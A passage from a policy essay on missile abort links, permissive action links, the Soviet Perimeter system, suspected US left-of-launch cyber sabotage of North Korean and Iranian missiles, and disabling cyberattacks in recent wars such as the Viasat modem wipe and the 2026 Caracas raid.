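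The disable code helps little here. Frankel excludes launch on warning from his instructions for sending it, since leaders would want to keep the option of destroying the missiles. If the attack were real and the enemy had stolen the destruct codes, the enemy could use them during those 20 minutes. The president could send the disable code once he was sure the attack was real, but the enemy would already know that and might use the destruct codes first.

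### The 2024 proposal for an abort link

Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, the head of a technology company, think officials have relied for two generations on an outdated view of what an enemy could do to a missile's electronics. They propose a one-way radio link that would let a president abort a launched missile. The order could make the rocket destroy itself on the way up, fly off into space, or disarm its warhead. The missile could receive the order for most of its flight, but hot ionised gas blocks radio signals as the warhead re-enters the atmosphere. That leaves at most a few seconds at the end of the flight when an order could get through.

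Allen and Levin note that navigation satellites already send messages at about 50 bits per second, which would be fast enough. At that rate, Frankel's 32-bit code would take less than a second to send, and a 256-bit code, which is practically impossible to guess, would take about five. Allen and Levin want the Pentagon to include the link in Sentinel, its programme to replace the Minuteman III at an estimated cost of $140 billion.

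Allen and Levin are convincing about the radio link, but Frankel had already shown in 1990 that an enemy was very unlikely to guess the code. Power's "knowledge agents" would be people who had learned the code some other way. Allen and Levin acknowledge that their scheme assumes nobody has tampered with the electronics, and they point to the safeguards at Sandia, the American laboratory that makes microelectronics for nuclear weapons. Those safeguards may be excellent, but a president would have to take them on trust, and the poor results of the Pentagon's 2014 review of American weapons in general are a reason for caution.

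Allen and Levin would also allow the codes to be set just before launch, which would give a spy very little time to steal them. But people carrying out an unauthorised launch might then set a code that the president did not have. In Frankel's design, the control centres receive the codes well in advance, so the president could still stop the missile, but a spy would have longer to copy them. Allen and Levin propose nothing like his disable code.

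Their main example is a false alarm in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was wrong. If the Soviet Union had retaliated, it would have needed abort links on its own missiles to stop them, and links on American missiles would have made no difference. This supports Frankel's point that each country depends on the other to install the device. Soviet leaders would also have had to stop every missile they had fired, which is much harder than stopping one.

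### Locks that prevent a launch

A permissive action link (PAL) acts earlier than a mechanism that destroys a missile in flight. It keeps the weapon from working until someone enters a code. An enemy would use a different method to turn a PAL against its owner.

| Safeguard | If no message arrives | How an enemy could use it to stop an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of bombers under Positive Control | The bomber does not attack | Block the attack order or forge the order to return |
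| Permissive action link | The weapon cannot fire | Keep the code from reaching the crew |
| Command destruct | The missile flies on | Send the destruct code |

American politicians became interested in locks partly because of weapons in allied countries. Jupiter missiles in Italy could be fired only with a key that an American officer held. Congressman Chet Holifield said at a closed hearing in February 1961 that the Italians would only have to hit the officer with a blackjack to get the key (quoted in the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)*, 2013). Stealing the key would be less useful if the weapon also needed a code that the officer did not have. According to Schlosser, all the armed services opposed the locks, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. President Kennedy ordered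 locks for the weapons in Europe anyway.

Missiles based in the United States took longer to get permissive action links (PALs). In September 1961 a committee under James Fletcher recommended a launch enable system for Minuteman, which would keep each missile disabled until a separate order arrived over the main alert network. The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) urged the service to install it immediately. But the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on PALs for the missile until officials had considered a feasibility report.

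Minuteman missiles eventually had locks, but SAC made them useless. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, says that the unlock code was 00000000 until 1977 and that the checklist told crews to make sure the panel still showed it. The Air Force assured Congress that nobody had ever used such a code, but Blair has the better evidence. He quotes a 1973 technical manual that gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and he found no step in the launch checklist for entering any other code. SAC's own history for 1977 also describes a plan to remove the code from the launch centres, so it must have been there until then.

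In a column that a blog reposted under the heading *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), Blair writes that SAC was much less worried about an unauthorised launch than about the locks interfering with a wartime order. When he told Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, McNamara asked, "Who the hell authorized that?" The island's government could make the same mistake. If it orders a stop mechanism that its generals do not want, they may install it and then quietly disable it.

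SAC changed the code to save money, not because it had become less afraid of the Soviets. It wanted to employ fewer crews, who would have to work more often and sleep on duty, so it had to relax the rule that two people must always watch each other. SAC therefore installed new panels that needed a code from outside, sent with the launch order.

Crews had very few ways to stop a Minuteman that seemed to be launching itself. According to a 1962 manual that Blair quotes, they could calibrate the missile, which would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, he says, a security team would park a truck on the silo lid and hope that it fell in and crushed the missile when the lid opened. Crews resorted to the truck a number of times during the Cold War. The Soviets could not have triggered this method by radio.

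The Navy resisted locks for longer. When Frankel wrote in 1990, thousands of nuclear weapons on American ships still had no PALs, and only the crews' procedures prevented an unauthorised launch. McNamara and another former defence secretary, Harold Brown, had argued for installing them. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were completely opposed. They were also very uncomfortable with destruct devices, mainly because these would make the weapons more complicated and less reliable. But they somewhat preferred them to PALs, because a destruct device would leave the captain free to fire and he would not be responsible for what happened afterwards. Officers therefore resisted stop mechanisms because they cared about reliability and about keeping decisions in their own hands, as well as because of what an enemy might do with the mechanisms.

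### The Soviet "dead hand"

Soviet leaders also feared that an attack would cut them off from their weapons. American presidents had dealt with this danger by secretly delegating launch authority in advance to senior and mid-grade commanders. Blair (2014) writes that Soviet leaders rejected this because it went against a political culture of central control. They built deep command bunkers and a "dead hand" system, called Perimeter, that automated retaliation. They also adopted launch on warning, and the National Security Archive thinks Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia still has such a policy.

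Perimeter reduces the reward for attacking the command system, which is also what the island's generals hope to do by removing their stop mechanism. An operation like Canopy Wing, the American plan to block Soviet communications, would achieve much less if the missiles would be launched anyway. But Perimeter, like the predelegation in Schneider's wargame, can deter an attacker only if he knows about it.

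An automated system of this kind would also be very hard to combine with a destruct device. Frankel's design needs someone to decide that a launch was a mistake and send the code within half an hour. Perimeter was meant for a war in which the people with that authority might be dead. If a communications failure set it off by mistake, the leaders would be alive and desperate to stop the missiles, but they might have no working link to send the order.

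## Left-of-launch operations against missile forces

The Soviet fear of losing the ability to launch has a modern counterpart, because American missile defence policy now openly includes attacks on missiles before launch. In 2013 General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that "cyberwarfare, directed energy and electronic attack" were becoming important additions to interceptors, which try to hit a missile in flight. He named no target, but a map in his policy paper showed a North Korean missile heading for the United States. *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017), a New York Times investigation carried by the Anchorage Daily News, reports this. The interceptors based in Alaska and California had failed 56% of their flight tests, even under near-perfect conditions.

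Congress then asked the U.S. Department of Defense to explain when it would use such attacks. In the public part of its reply, *Declaratory Policy, Concept of Operations, and Employment Guidelines for Left-of-Launch Capability* (2017), the department reserves the right to take "kinetic or non-kinetic measures" against an adversary's missiles before launch. Vipin Narang, a nuclear strategist at MIT, told The Daily Beast that this would certainly cover cyberattacks on a missile's guidance or command system.

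Before a war, an attack that amounted to a use of force would probably need the president's approval, and he would have to justify it as self-defence against an imminent attack. Once a war had begun, commanders could order such attacks as part of normal operations. The Pentagon adds that being ready to act "requires preparation well before that threat materializes", and that gathering intelligence and developing the tools would not necessarily count as a use of force. Preparing an exploit may mean breaking into the missile network in peacetime, and Acton thinks a rival could mistake this for the start of an attack.

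In judging whether an attack is imminent, the Pentagon would consider whether it might miss "a limited window of opportunity" to prevent the harm, and whether it was likely to get other chances. An exploit that may soon stop working shortens that window, so on this reading of the law its owner has a legal reason to act quickly as well as a strategic one.

The Pentagon expects commanders to combine left-of-launch attacks with ordinary air power, including strikes on air defences and sweeps against enemy fighters, but warns that even the full combination might not be completely effective. Pairing disabling attacks with destructive ones in this way would make a halt worth triggering.

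The 2019 Missile Defense Review reserved pre-launch attacks for wartime. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *MDR Fact Sheet* (2019), the strategy includes "attack operations to defeat missile threats prior to launch" if deterrence fails and a conflict follows. The review refers to a "conflict with a rogue state, or within a region", as quoted by the political science site Good Authority.

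President Trump did not repeat that limit in January 2025, when he ordered a national missile shield. In *Executive Order 14186—The Iron Dome for America* (2025), he told the defence secretary to plan for "capabilities to defeat missile attacks prior to launch and in the boost phase", the first few minutes of flight. He wanted the shield to protect the country from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which must include Russia and China. He also promised to guarantee America's own "secure second-strike capability", meaning forces that could retaliate after any attack. A Russian planner may conclude from these two aims together that the United States wants to keep its own deterrent reliable while undermining Russia's. That may be unfair, since the clause on pre-launch attacks names no country, but planners have to consider the possibility.

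South Korea has its own plan, called Kill Chain, to strike North Korean missiles when it sees signs of an imminent launch, and another, announced in 2016, to retaliate against the North's leadership. Both depend heavily on missiles and aircraft, so a North Korean officer whose launcher stopped responding in a crisis would have good reason to expect a missile or air strike next.

### The North Korean missile tests

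The Times reported that in early 2014 President Obama ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic strikes on North Korea's missile programme, in the hope of ruining test launches in their first seconds. Many of the North's military rockets then blew up, broke apart or veered off course. The journalists relied on public records and interviews with unnamed officials, and agreed to withhold details that might help North Korea defend itself. They accepted that some failures were accidents, but wrote that by most accounts the American programme had made things worse for the North.

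Their main statistic concerned the Musudan, a missile that can reach the American base on Guam. North Korea tested it eight times in 2016 and seven of the tests failed, which is the source of the 88% failure rate in many later reports. A follow-up by the Times, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried as *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken*, gives a normal failure rate of 5 to 10% for development flights. If the Musudan's real rate had been 10% and the tests were independent, the chance of at least seven failures would have been about one in 1.4 million. Something was clearly wrong with the missile, but the cause may not have been sabotage.

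John Schilling, a specialist on North Korean rockets, had offered a more ordinary explanation nine months before the Times story. Engineers usually need several months to find and fix the cause of a rocket failure, he wrote in 38 North's *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?* (2016). North Korea tried again after less than two weeks, then again a month later, so it was probably launching missiles with the same fault each time. It had also lengthened the fuel tanks of an old Soviet design by two or three metres, and any original Soviet parts would have been at least 40 years old. Schilling had once seen rocket engines fail just because the manufacturer moved production from England to Ireland.

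Schilling compares the Musudan with Vanguard, an early American satellite rocket. Under intense political pressure, the Americans launched six Vanguards about a month apart, and five failed without any enemy interference. A missile with that 83% failure rate would have about a 60% chance of failing seven or more of the Musudan's eight tests. Six launches of a different rocket are weak evidence, but they make the Musudan's 88% failure rate look much less remarkable than the comparison with 5 to 10% does.

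Schiller and Hayes (2017), in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?*, doubt that hackers could have got into the missiles. The Scud, an older Soviet missile, has a mechanical guidance system close to that of the German V-2, with no code to alter. The Musudan seems to derive from the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile of the 1960s. If it kept the original guidance, it would be equally immune. If it had modern guidance, the attacker would have to know which software the North Koreans used and get malware into it, probably without a wireless or internet connection.

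This is a stronger argument against hacking the guidance than against sabotage in general. Schilling thought imported parts would be an easier target. In Axios' *Experts say the U.S. could have cyber sabotaged North Korea's missile*, a former National Security Agency cyber expert said the United States could have planted malware along the supply chain and written it to act when it detected ignition or flight. Schiller and Hayes consider even that unlikely, because the United States would have to identify the right black-market shipments.

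The Times saw another sign of sabotage in the declining reliability of North Korea's rockets, since rocket programmes normally become more reliable as engineers gain experience. But the North was no longer building the same rockets. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reliability of Old vs New Missiles* shows that the North's older missiles continued to do very well under Kim Jong Un, while the ones still in development often failed. *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?*, by the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis (2017), adds that many of the new missiles, especially the solid-fuelled ones, were working fine. The sceptics have the better case on the Musudan, though they can't rule out that sabotage caused one or two of the failures.

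Officials confirmed far less than the headlines suggested. Dempsey announced the general approach, and a Pentagon official, Brian McKeon, told lawmakers in April 2016 about efforts to deal with missile threats "before they are launched", according to Task & Purpose. When a Russian journalist challenged Secretary of State Rex Tillerson about cyberattacks on Iran and North Korea, he defended using "cybertools to disrupt weapons programs" but did not confirm that the United States had used them on North Korea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise the North Korean nuclear program* (2017), an entry in a database of cyber operations, lists the attacker only as "believed to be the United States". The accounts of the 2014 order, its targets and its supposed success all come from unnamed sources.

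According to the second Times story, even people inside U.S. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency found it nearly impossible to tell whether they had caused a particular missile failure, because the evidence was in fragments at the bottom of the sea. Such failures are therefore poor evidence of how reliable an exploit is. If an agency attacks a missile that was going to fail anyway, it may credit the exploit, and after seven such failures it could be very confident in an exploit that had never worked. The Times also noted that a success, real or imagined, helps an agency ask for more money.

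In Good Authority's *The U.S. wants to stop North Korean missiles before they launch* (2017), Gartzke and Lindsay distinguish sabotaging missile tests from disabling the launch system just before an attack. They see some logic in sabotaging tests, which slows down a weapons programme, but they think disabling the launch system makes nuclear war more likely. Even if the Times was right about everything, it described only the sabotage of tests. The saboteur had months to prepare for each test and had to stop one missile at a time. To halt a force in a crisis, a saboteur would have to stop many weapons at once, at a moment he might not have chosen.

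### The 2019 attack on Iranian missile control

A report about Iran describes an operation closer to a halt. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump prepared a retaliatory strike but called it off. Lewis and Unal (2019), in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems*, write that news then emerged of American cyberattacks on Iranian weapons systems, intended to stop Iran from firing missiles at American forces in the region. Here too the press relied on unnamed officials. Iran's telecommunications minister said that no American cyberattack had succeeded. There is no public sign that Iran tried to fire the missiles, so neither side's account establishes whether they would have worked.

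If the report is true, the United States disabled part of a missile force during a crisis and then did not bomb it. That counts somewhat against the argument about halt channels, in which the disabling attack begins a larger one. It also fits Schneider's wargame, where many players said they used the exploit because it seemed milder than the alternatives. Iran didn't respond by launching its remaining missiles in the following days, but it had no nuclear force to lose and could see that the United States had just decided against a strike.

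### Making the victim doubt itself

Hidden sabotage may be more useful for undermining confidence in a project than for breaking equipment. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models an attack that causes no physical damage and only makes a project look less likely to succeed. The paper begins with Stuxnet. Up to 10% of the centrifuges at Natanz might normally have failed, but perhaps more than 20% did. Iran fired nuclear scientists. A participant in the operation said the failures were meant to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid".

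In the model, state A threatens sanctions unless state B gives up a weapons project. The project's true chance of success is b, which B can't observe. B sees only its test results, which suggest a chance θ. Without sabotage, θ = b. With sabotage, θ = b/(1 + γ), where γ measures how much worse the project looks than it is. B doesn't know whether A is able to sabotage it, and puts the probability that A is *not* at p. It therefore estimates its real chance of success as

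pθ + (1 − p)(1 + γ)θ.

B gives up if this estimate, multiplied by the value of the weapon, is less than the cost of the sanctions.

Suppose the sanctions cost B 30% of what the weapon is worth, and sabotage makes the project look half as promising as it is (γ = 1). If sabotage were impossible, B would abandon any project with a true chance of success below 30%. The table shows what happens when sabotage is possible and only a capable A uses it.

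| B's estimate of the chance that A can sabotage the project | B abandons a sabotaged project if its true chance is below | B abandons an untouched project if its true chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |
| Almost 100% | 30% | 15% |

When B hardly suspects sabotage, sabotage can persuade it to drop a project that would probably have worked. As B grows more suspicious, it raises its estimate of the project's chance of success to correct for sabotage, and by the bottom row sabotage achieves nothing. Yet A can't simply stop, because B would go on correcting for sabotage that was no longer happening and would persist with projects whose real chance was as low as 15%. A would do better if it could prove it had given up the capability, but B has no reason to believe such a claim. Suspicion also hurts an A that never had the capability, so Vićić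 and colleagues advise states not to encourage exaggerated ideas of what they can do.

The model probably overstates the saboteur's gain a little. It keeps B's estimate of the chance that A is capable fixed however bad B's test results are, even though bad results are evidence of sabotage. If every value of b is equally likely and B's estimate starts at one in two, poor results should raise it to two in three. The 40% in the table then falls to 36%, which still leaves the saboteur a gain.

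The history fits the model loosely. Iran became more willing to negotiate during the years of Stuxnet, although Vićić and colleagues accept that nobody can know what it would have done without the virus. After Stuxnet became public, Iranian officials blamed sabotage for a fire at Natanz in 2020 and suspected sabotage again after a blackout in 2021. The foreign minister said the blackout would strengthen Iran's position in the nuclear talks.

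North Korea is weaker evidence. Vićić and colleagues call the existence of the American operation "highly uncertain", but argue that a leader who expected sabotage would not lose faith in his engineers. Kim held galas for his missile scientists, built them luxury apartments and gave one of them a piggyback ride. He might have done the same if nobody had sabotaged his missiles, or if he wanted the weapons so much that no plausible run of failures would have deterred him.

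Suspected sabotage may be almost reassuring to an engineer who is developing a missile, because it implies that the design is sound and the missile will fly once he finds the malware. But it should worry the commander of a force already in service. Suppose that four of the island's 20 drones fail to respond during an exercise. If the cause is a software bug, the commander can expect about 16 to work in a war. If the neighbour was testing a way to halt them, he may have none. A state that has learned to expect sabotage therefore has more reason to finish its weapons, but once it has them, it fears that they won't work. If the weapons are automated drones, a few unexplained failures might persuade the owner to remove their stop mechanism.

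### Does disabling missiles make a crisis safer?

Defenders of left-of-launch operations begin by arguing that the alternatives are bad. Obama told aides that he would have targeted North Korea's leaders and weapons sites if he had thought it would work, but the United States could rarely know where they were. Air strikes would also kill people and might restart the Korean War. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, said he sympathized with the view that anything that might stop an unpredictable leader from using nuclear weapons was worth trying.

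Disabling some missiles also leaves fewer for the interceptors to hit. Suppose North Korea fires ten missiles and the United States fires one interceptor at each. If the interceptors succeed 44% of the time, as they did in tests, an average of 5.6 missiles get through. If a cyberattack has already stopped five missiles, the average falls to 2.8. In practice the defenders would fire several interceptors at each missile, so both figures are too high. If the missiles were nuclear, the cyberattack might save several cities, and it could be carried out without killing anyone.

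On the same numbers, the exploit gives a president very little reason to start a war, though he would use it if one came. It raises the chance that every missile fails to get through from about 0.03% to 1.6%, so he would still expect to lose at least one city. He would be tempted to attack only if he believed the exploit would stop nearly every missile, and that belief is easier to form than it should be, because it is hard to learn anything from failed tests. He might accept a less effective exploit against conventional missiles. The Atlantic Council's *Left of Launch* (2017) applies the idea to shorter-range missiles such as the Russian Iskander, and if a conventional one got through, he might lose an airfield rather than a city.

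Lewis and Unal argue that a state losing confidence in its missiles may fire them in a conflict while it still can. Doubt alone could be enough to cause this, even if the United States is bluffing about its ability to disable the missiles. According to The Diplomat's *North Korea, US ‘Left of Launch’ Cyber Capabilities, and Deterrence*, frightening North Korea would be especially dangerous because it already plans to use nuclear weapons early against military targets in the region and keep its intercontinental missiles in reserve. The article warns against giving Kim a reason to delegate launch authority in advance.

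This argument depends on when the victim thinks the sabotage takes effect. If malware in the missile acts at ignition, firing early doesn't help, because the missile will fail whenever it is launched. Its owner would only provoke an attack and reveal that his deterrent was broken. That may be why vulnerable players in Schneider's wargame so often said the weakness had restrained them. If the enemy instead has to send a command, the missiles work until he chooses to send it, so their owner has a reason to use them first. A vulnerable halt channel is of this second type, so the critics' fear applies better to automated forces with a remote stop than to the supply-chain sabotage that the United States may have tried in North Korea.

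Critics also doubt that leaders would control these operations closely enough. The Pentagon told Congress in 2017 that the president would probably have to approve a pre-war use of force. But according to Stevens, in *Cyber Doctrines and the Risk of Nuclear Crisis Instability*, a 2018 presidential memorandum removed an Obama-era rule requiring the president to approve cyber operations. Senior civilians may therefore not know which networks their own side has entered, which would make it hard to assure a frightened rival that nobody has touched its nuclear forces. The Times also raised the concern that Russia and China might feel free to do the same to American missiles.

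### How North Korea responded

North Korea's first reported response was to hunt for spies. After the last Musudan failure of 2016, Kim was said to have ordered an investigation into whether the United States was sabotaging the tests. The Times reported that North Korea also improved its cyber defences. A state that believed the rumours would take these steps even if the rumours were false. Schiller and Hayes wondered whether someone had leaked the story to start a purge in the missile programme.

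North Korea hides its missiles by moving them around on trucks, as critics would expect of a state that feared a disabling attack. But it had shown off the truck-mounted Musudan in 2010, four years before Obama's reported order. Mobile launchers are a good defence against bombs, and the North had feared American bombs for decades.

North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 looks more like the response that critics feared. The law keeps all nuclear forces under Kim's sole command, but if a hostile attack endangers the command system, it requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike under a plan decided in advance. This is close to what one team in Schneider's wargame ordered, and to the purpose of Perimeter. The clause neither mentions nor excludes cyberattacks.

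A simpler explanation is that Kim feared being killed. South Korea had a plan to strike the northern leadership, and the president who took office there in May 2022 had spoken openly of pre-emptive attack. Automatic retaliation would deter such a strike as well as it would deter hackers. North Korea also used the law to announce that it would not bargain its weapons away. The law came more than five years after the Times story, and no public evidence connects the two.

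Passing the law was easy for Kim, and he may have done nothing more. To make the threat real, he would have to give officers launch orders that they could carry out without him, which is dangerous for a dictator. Foreign governments can't see whether he has done so. If he has, an American operator who shut down the North's command network to prevent a launch might lead those officers to fire their missiles.

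## Disabling attacks in the opening hours of wars

Nobody outside North Korea knows what its officers would do if their command network failed, but in several recent wars an army's communications, power or air defences failed as a physical attack began. The table compares the four cases with the best public evidence.

| Operation | What the attacker disabled | When, relative to the physical attack | For how long | Military result |
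|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems | Began with the first strikes, but did most damage over an hour later | Days for the network, weeks for many modems | Disputed, probably small |
| American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Reportedly a system that air defence missiles relied on | During the raid, nine days after Israel began the war | Not disclosed | Officials say it helped stop Iran firing at American aircraft |
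| American raid on Caracas, January 2026 | Electric power, and reportedly radars and radios | As the helicopters approached | Minutes to days, depending on the district | The raid succeeded, with many other causes |
| American and Israeli attack on Iran, February 2026 | Communications and sensors | Just before the first strikes | Four hours or more than two days, depending on the account | Surprise, but Iran still fired hundreds of missiles |

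As far as the public record shows, none of these attacks triggered a stop mechanism in a weapon. They are evidence on whether attackers try to disable an enemy's forces first, and on how much this helps them.

### The attack on Viasat's modems

Viasat, an American company, owned the KA-SAT satellite network, which provided broadband across Europe. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attack began at about 0302 UTC on 24 February. That was 5:02 a.m. in Kyiv, about when the first Russian missiles struck. Malicious traffic from modems inside Ukraine made it hard for other modems to stay online. A worse attack began at about 0415 UTC. Over some 45 minutes, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network and did not try to reconnect.

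The intruder had got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect remotely. From there the intruder reached the management network, which engineers use to run the system, and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data that each modem needed to get online. The attack closely resembles the capture of a halt channel. The modems accepted the commands because they came from the management network, so better encryption on the satellite link would not have helped.

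The security firm SentinelOne called Viasat's account "somewhat plausible but incomplete", Telecoms Tech News reported. SentinelOne had found malware, which it named AcidRain, that was designed to wipe modems and routers. Viasat confirmed the same day that the attacker had used AcidRain. SentinelOne also saw similarities between AcidRain and an earlier program, VPNFilter, which EuRepoC's *Major Cyber Incident* links to the Russian hacking group Sandworm. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack in May 2022.

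Viasat had largely stabilised the network within hours, but many customers waited much longer for service. Viasat could repair some modems over the air. A factory reset would have fixed the others, but Viasat found it quicker to replace them, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000. So a halt can outlast the attacker's access by weeks if it also breaks the link that the owner would use to undo it. If the island's neighbour wiped the radios on 1,000 drones, and the island had 20 repair teams that each took 15 minutes to fix a drone, the last drone would be working after twelve and a half hours, provided that all the drones were on land and the teams were not being bombed.

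According to Viasat, several thousand customers lost service in Ukraine and tens of thousands lost it elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, 5,800 wind turbines made by Enercon lost remote monitoring and control. They kept generating power because they could run without a connection, as can a weapon designed to keep operating when its link fails.

The effect on Ukrainian command is harder to establish. Viasat says the attack did not affect the government customers it managed directly. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case page from NATO's cyber defence centre, cites experts who claimed that the network also served the Ukrainian military. Both statements could be true, because Viasat sold the affected service through distributors and would not necessarily have known if an army unit had an ordinary subscription. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke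 of a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later said that the army had relied mainly on land lines and used the satellite service as a backup.

Bateman, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, considers it "plausible—though unconfirmed" that the attack made front-line communications worse. He thinks ordinary jamming had more effect, giving the Russians a tactical edge in the battle for Kyiv, though they still lost it. If Zhora's later account is right, the best-documented disabling attack of any recent war achieved little because the victims had another way to communicate.

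### Air defences that did not fire

A much older, unproven story would be the closest precedent for a triggered halt if it were true. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, and Syrian air defences failed to stop them. Bloggers speculated that a chipmaker had hidden a "kill switch" in the commercial processors of a Syrian radar and that someone had set it off with a coded signal. The magazine IEEE Spectrum repeated the idea in 2008, as speculation. The story has often been repeated since, but nobody has publicly produced the chip, a document or a named witness. Jamming or bombing a radar site could have had the same effect, and press reports at the time mentioned both.

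The claim about Iran in June 2025 has better support, though it also comes from unnamed people. *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (The Record, 2026) cites several American officials who said a cyberattack helped keep Iran from launching surface-to-air missiles at American aircraft. The attackers hit a separate military system connected to the fortified nuclear sites instead of breaking into the sites themselves. They hit it at what operators call an "aim point", which might be a router or a server, but officials would not say which. U.S. Cyber Command confirmed only that it had supported the operation.

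If this is accurate, an attacker who finds one component that all the weapons depend on can stop them from firing without getting into the weapons or their controls. An automated force could therefore still have something for an enemy to switch off even if its owner removed the stop mechanism.

It is much less clear that the cyberattack was needed. Seven B-2 stealth bombers, which are hard to detect by radar, dropped the heavy bombs, and DefenseScoop (2025) reports that some of the other aircraft served as decoys. Israel had also been bombing Iran's defences for nine days. Any of these could explain why no missiles were fired at the aircraft, and an official who knows about the cyberattack may not know how much the other factors contributed.

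### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026 American forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that as the helicopters approached, the United States "began layering different effects" from Cyber Command, Space Command and others to "create a pathway" for them (DefenseScoop). President Trump said the lights of Caracas were largely off "due to a certain expertise that we have" (Rev, *Trump speaks after US strikes Venezuela and Captures Maduro*). Unnamed officials later told the New York Times that cyberattacks had cut the power and disabled air defence radars (SecurityWeek, *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*). Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) attributed the blackout to manipulated control systems and ruled out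 bombed towers or severed lines as the cause.

The photographs make it hard to believe that a cyberattack caused the blackout. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes bullet holes, wrecked equipment and oil leaks at substations in the city. The experts it consulted thought the damage could explain the outages without any hacking. Venezuela's electricity company said in a statement quoted by Airwars (2026) that the attack had severely damaged two substations and put several lines out of service. When CyberScoop asked the Pentagon and Cyber Command, neither had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack was the cause.

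The length of the outages is a better clue to their cause than anything officials said. The New York Times reported that most residents lost power for only a few minutes, but that some districts near the base where Maduro was staying lost it for three days, according to Ars Technica's *Why I'm withholding certainty that "precise" US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (2026). Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, told CyberScoop that very few areas lost power, some for minutes and others for a couple of hours. The accounts differ in detail, but both include brief outages that hacking might cause and longer ones that look like the result of broken equipment.

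Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, suggested to CyberScoop how cyber and missile attacks could work together. A cyberattack is temporary, so the attacker uses it first to let more missiles through, and the missiles then keep the power off after the cyberattack's effects end. He thought finding the cyber targets had probably taken months, and finding the physical ones days.

Venezuela was also an unusually easy target. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the country's power grid had been failing for years and that nobody outside knows how many of its air defences worked. The American force included Growler aircraft, which jam radars, and may have used graphite bombs, which short-circuit power lines. RUSI concludes that other factors were decisive even if a cyberattack caused the blackout. Funk's *'Operation Absolute Resolve' Relied on Precise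 Timing, Elaborate Coordination, and Skillful Execution* notes that defenders' fire hit one of the helicopters, so some of them could evidently still fight.

### The attack on Iran in February 2026

American officials were more open about Iran. In the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, a briefing of 2 March 2026, Caine said that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers" on 28 February. They disrupted Iran's ability to see and communicate before more than 100 aircraft attacked at 9:45 a.m. Tehran time. Caine said that the space and cyber operations had left Iran unable to "see, coordinate, or respond effectively".

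In the same briefing he said that American and allied defences had intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles in the first 57 hours. Hegseth described Iranian missiles and drones hitting hotels and airports in neighbouring countries. So Iran could still respond, though less effectively than it wanted. Without the disruption it might have fired more or aimed better, but neither man gave an estimate. This is discouraging for an attacker who hopes that a halt will prevent retaliation, because Iran was much weaker than the United States, which had spent months, and for some targets years, preparing.

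A smaller outage may have mattered more. Uren (2026), in *The Four-Hour Cyber War on Iran*, summarises a Financial Times report that a cyber operation disrupted mobile phones near the compound of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so that his guards could not be warned of the strike that killed him. *Why cyber dogs have yet to bark loudly* (2022) had listed flooding an opponent's phone system with calls as one way hacking might help an army. Such a disruption only has to last until the bombs land, so it is far easier than keeping a whole defence force idle while a landing force crosses the sea.

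Uren thinks the attackers' advantage in cyberspace lasted only a few hours. Israel had watched Tehran through hacked traffic cameras, but bombing changed people's movements and made the pictures less useful. About four hours in, Iran shut down the internet across the country, as it usually does during unrest, and Uren doubts hackers were the only reason. But he suggests that a successful cyber campaign may push the victim into drastic measures that also end the attacker's access. The island would be taking a similar measure if it disconnected its drones' receivers.

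Caine said the disruption continued through all 57 hours. Uren was judging from press reports, so the two may have been talking about different operations. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* leaves open whether cyber operations are mainly useful for a first strike or can sustain physical effects afterwards.

### Do cyberattacks change the fighting?

Before these cases, the best systematic evidence showed that cyberattacks had little or no effect on fighting. It came from Kostyuk and Zhukov's *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), the first statistical study of how cyberattacks relate to physical violence during a war. They tested whether fighting changed after cyberattacks, and vice versa, using records of events in the conflict that began in Ukraine in 2014 and additional data from Syria's civil war. In Ukraine, hackers on both sides had trouble even responding to events on the battlefield.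 In Syria, the timing of cyberattacks was unrelated to the fighting. Kostyuk and Zhukov concluded that such attacks were "not (yet) effective" as tools of coercion in war.

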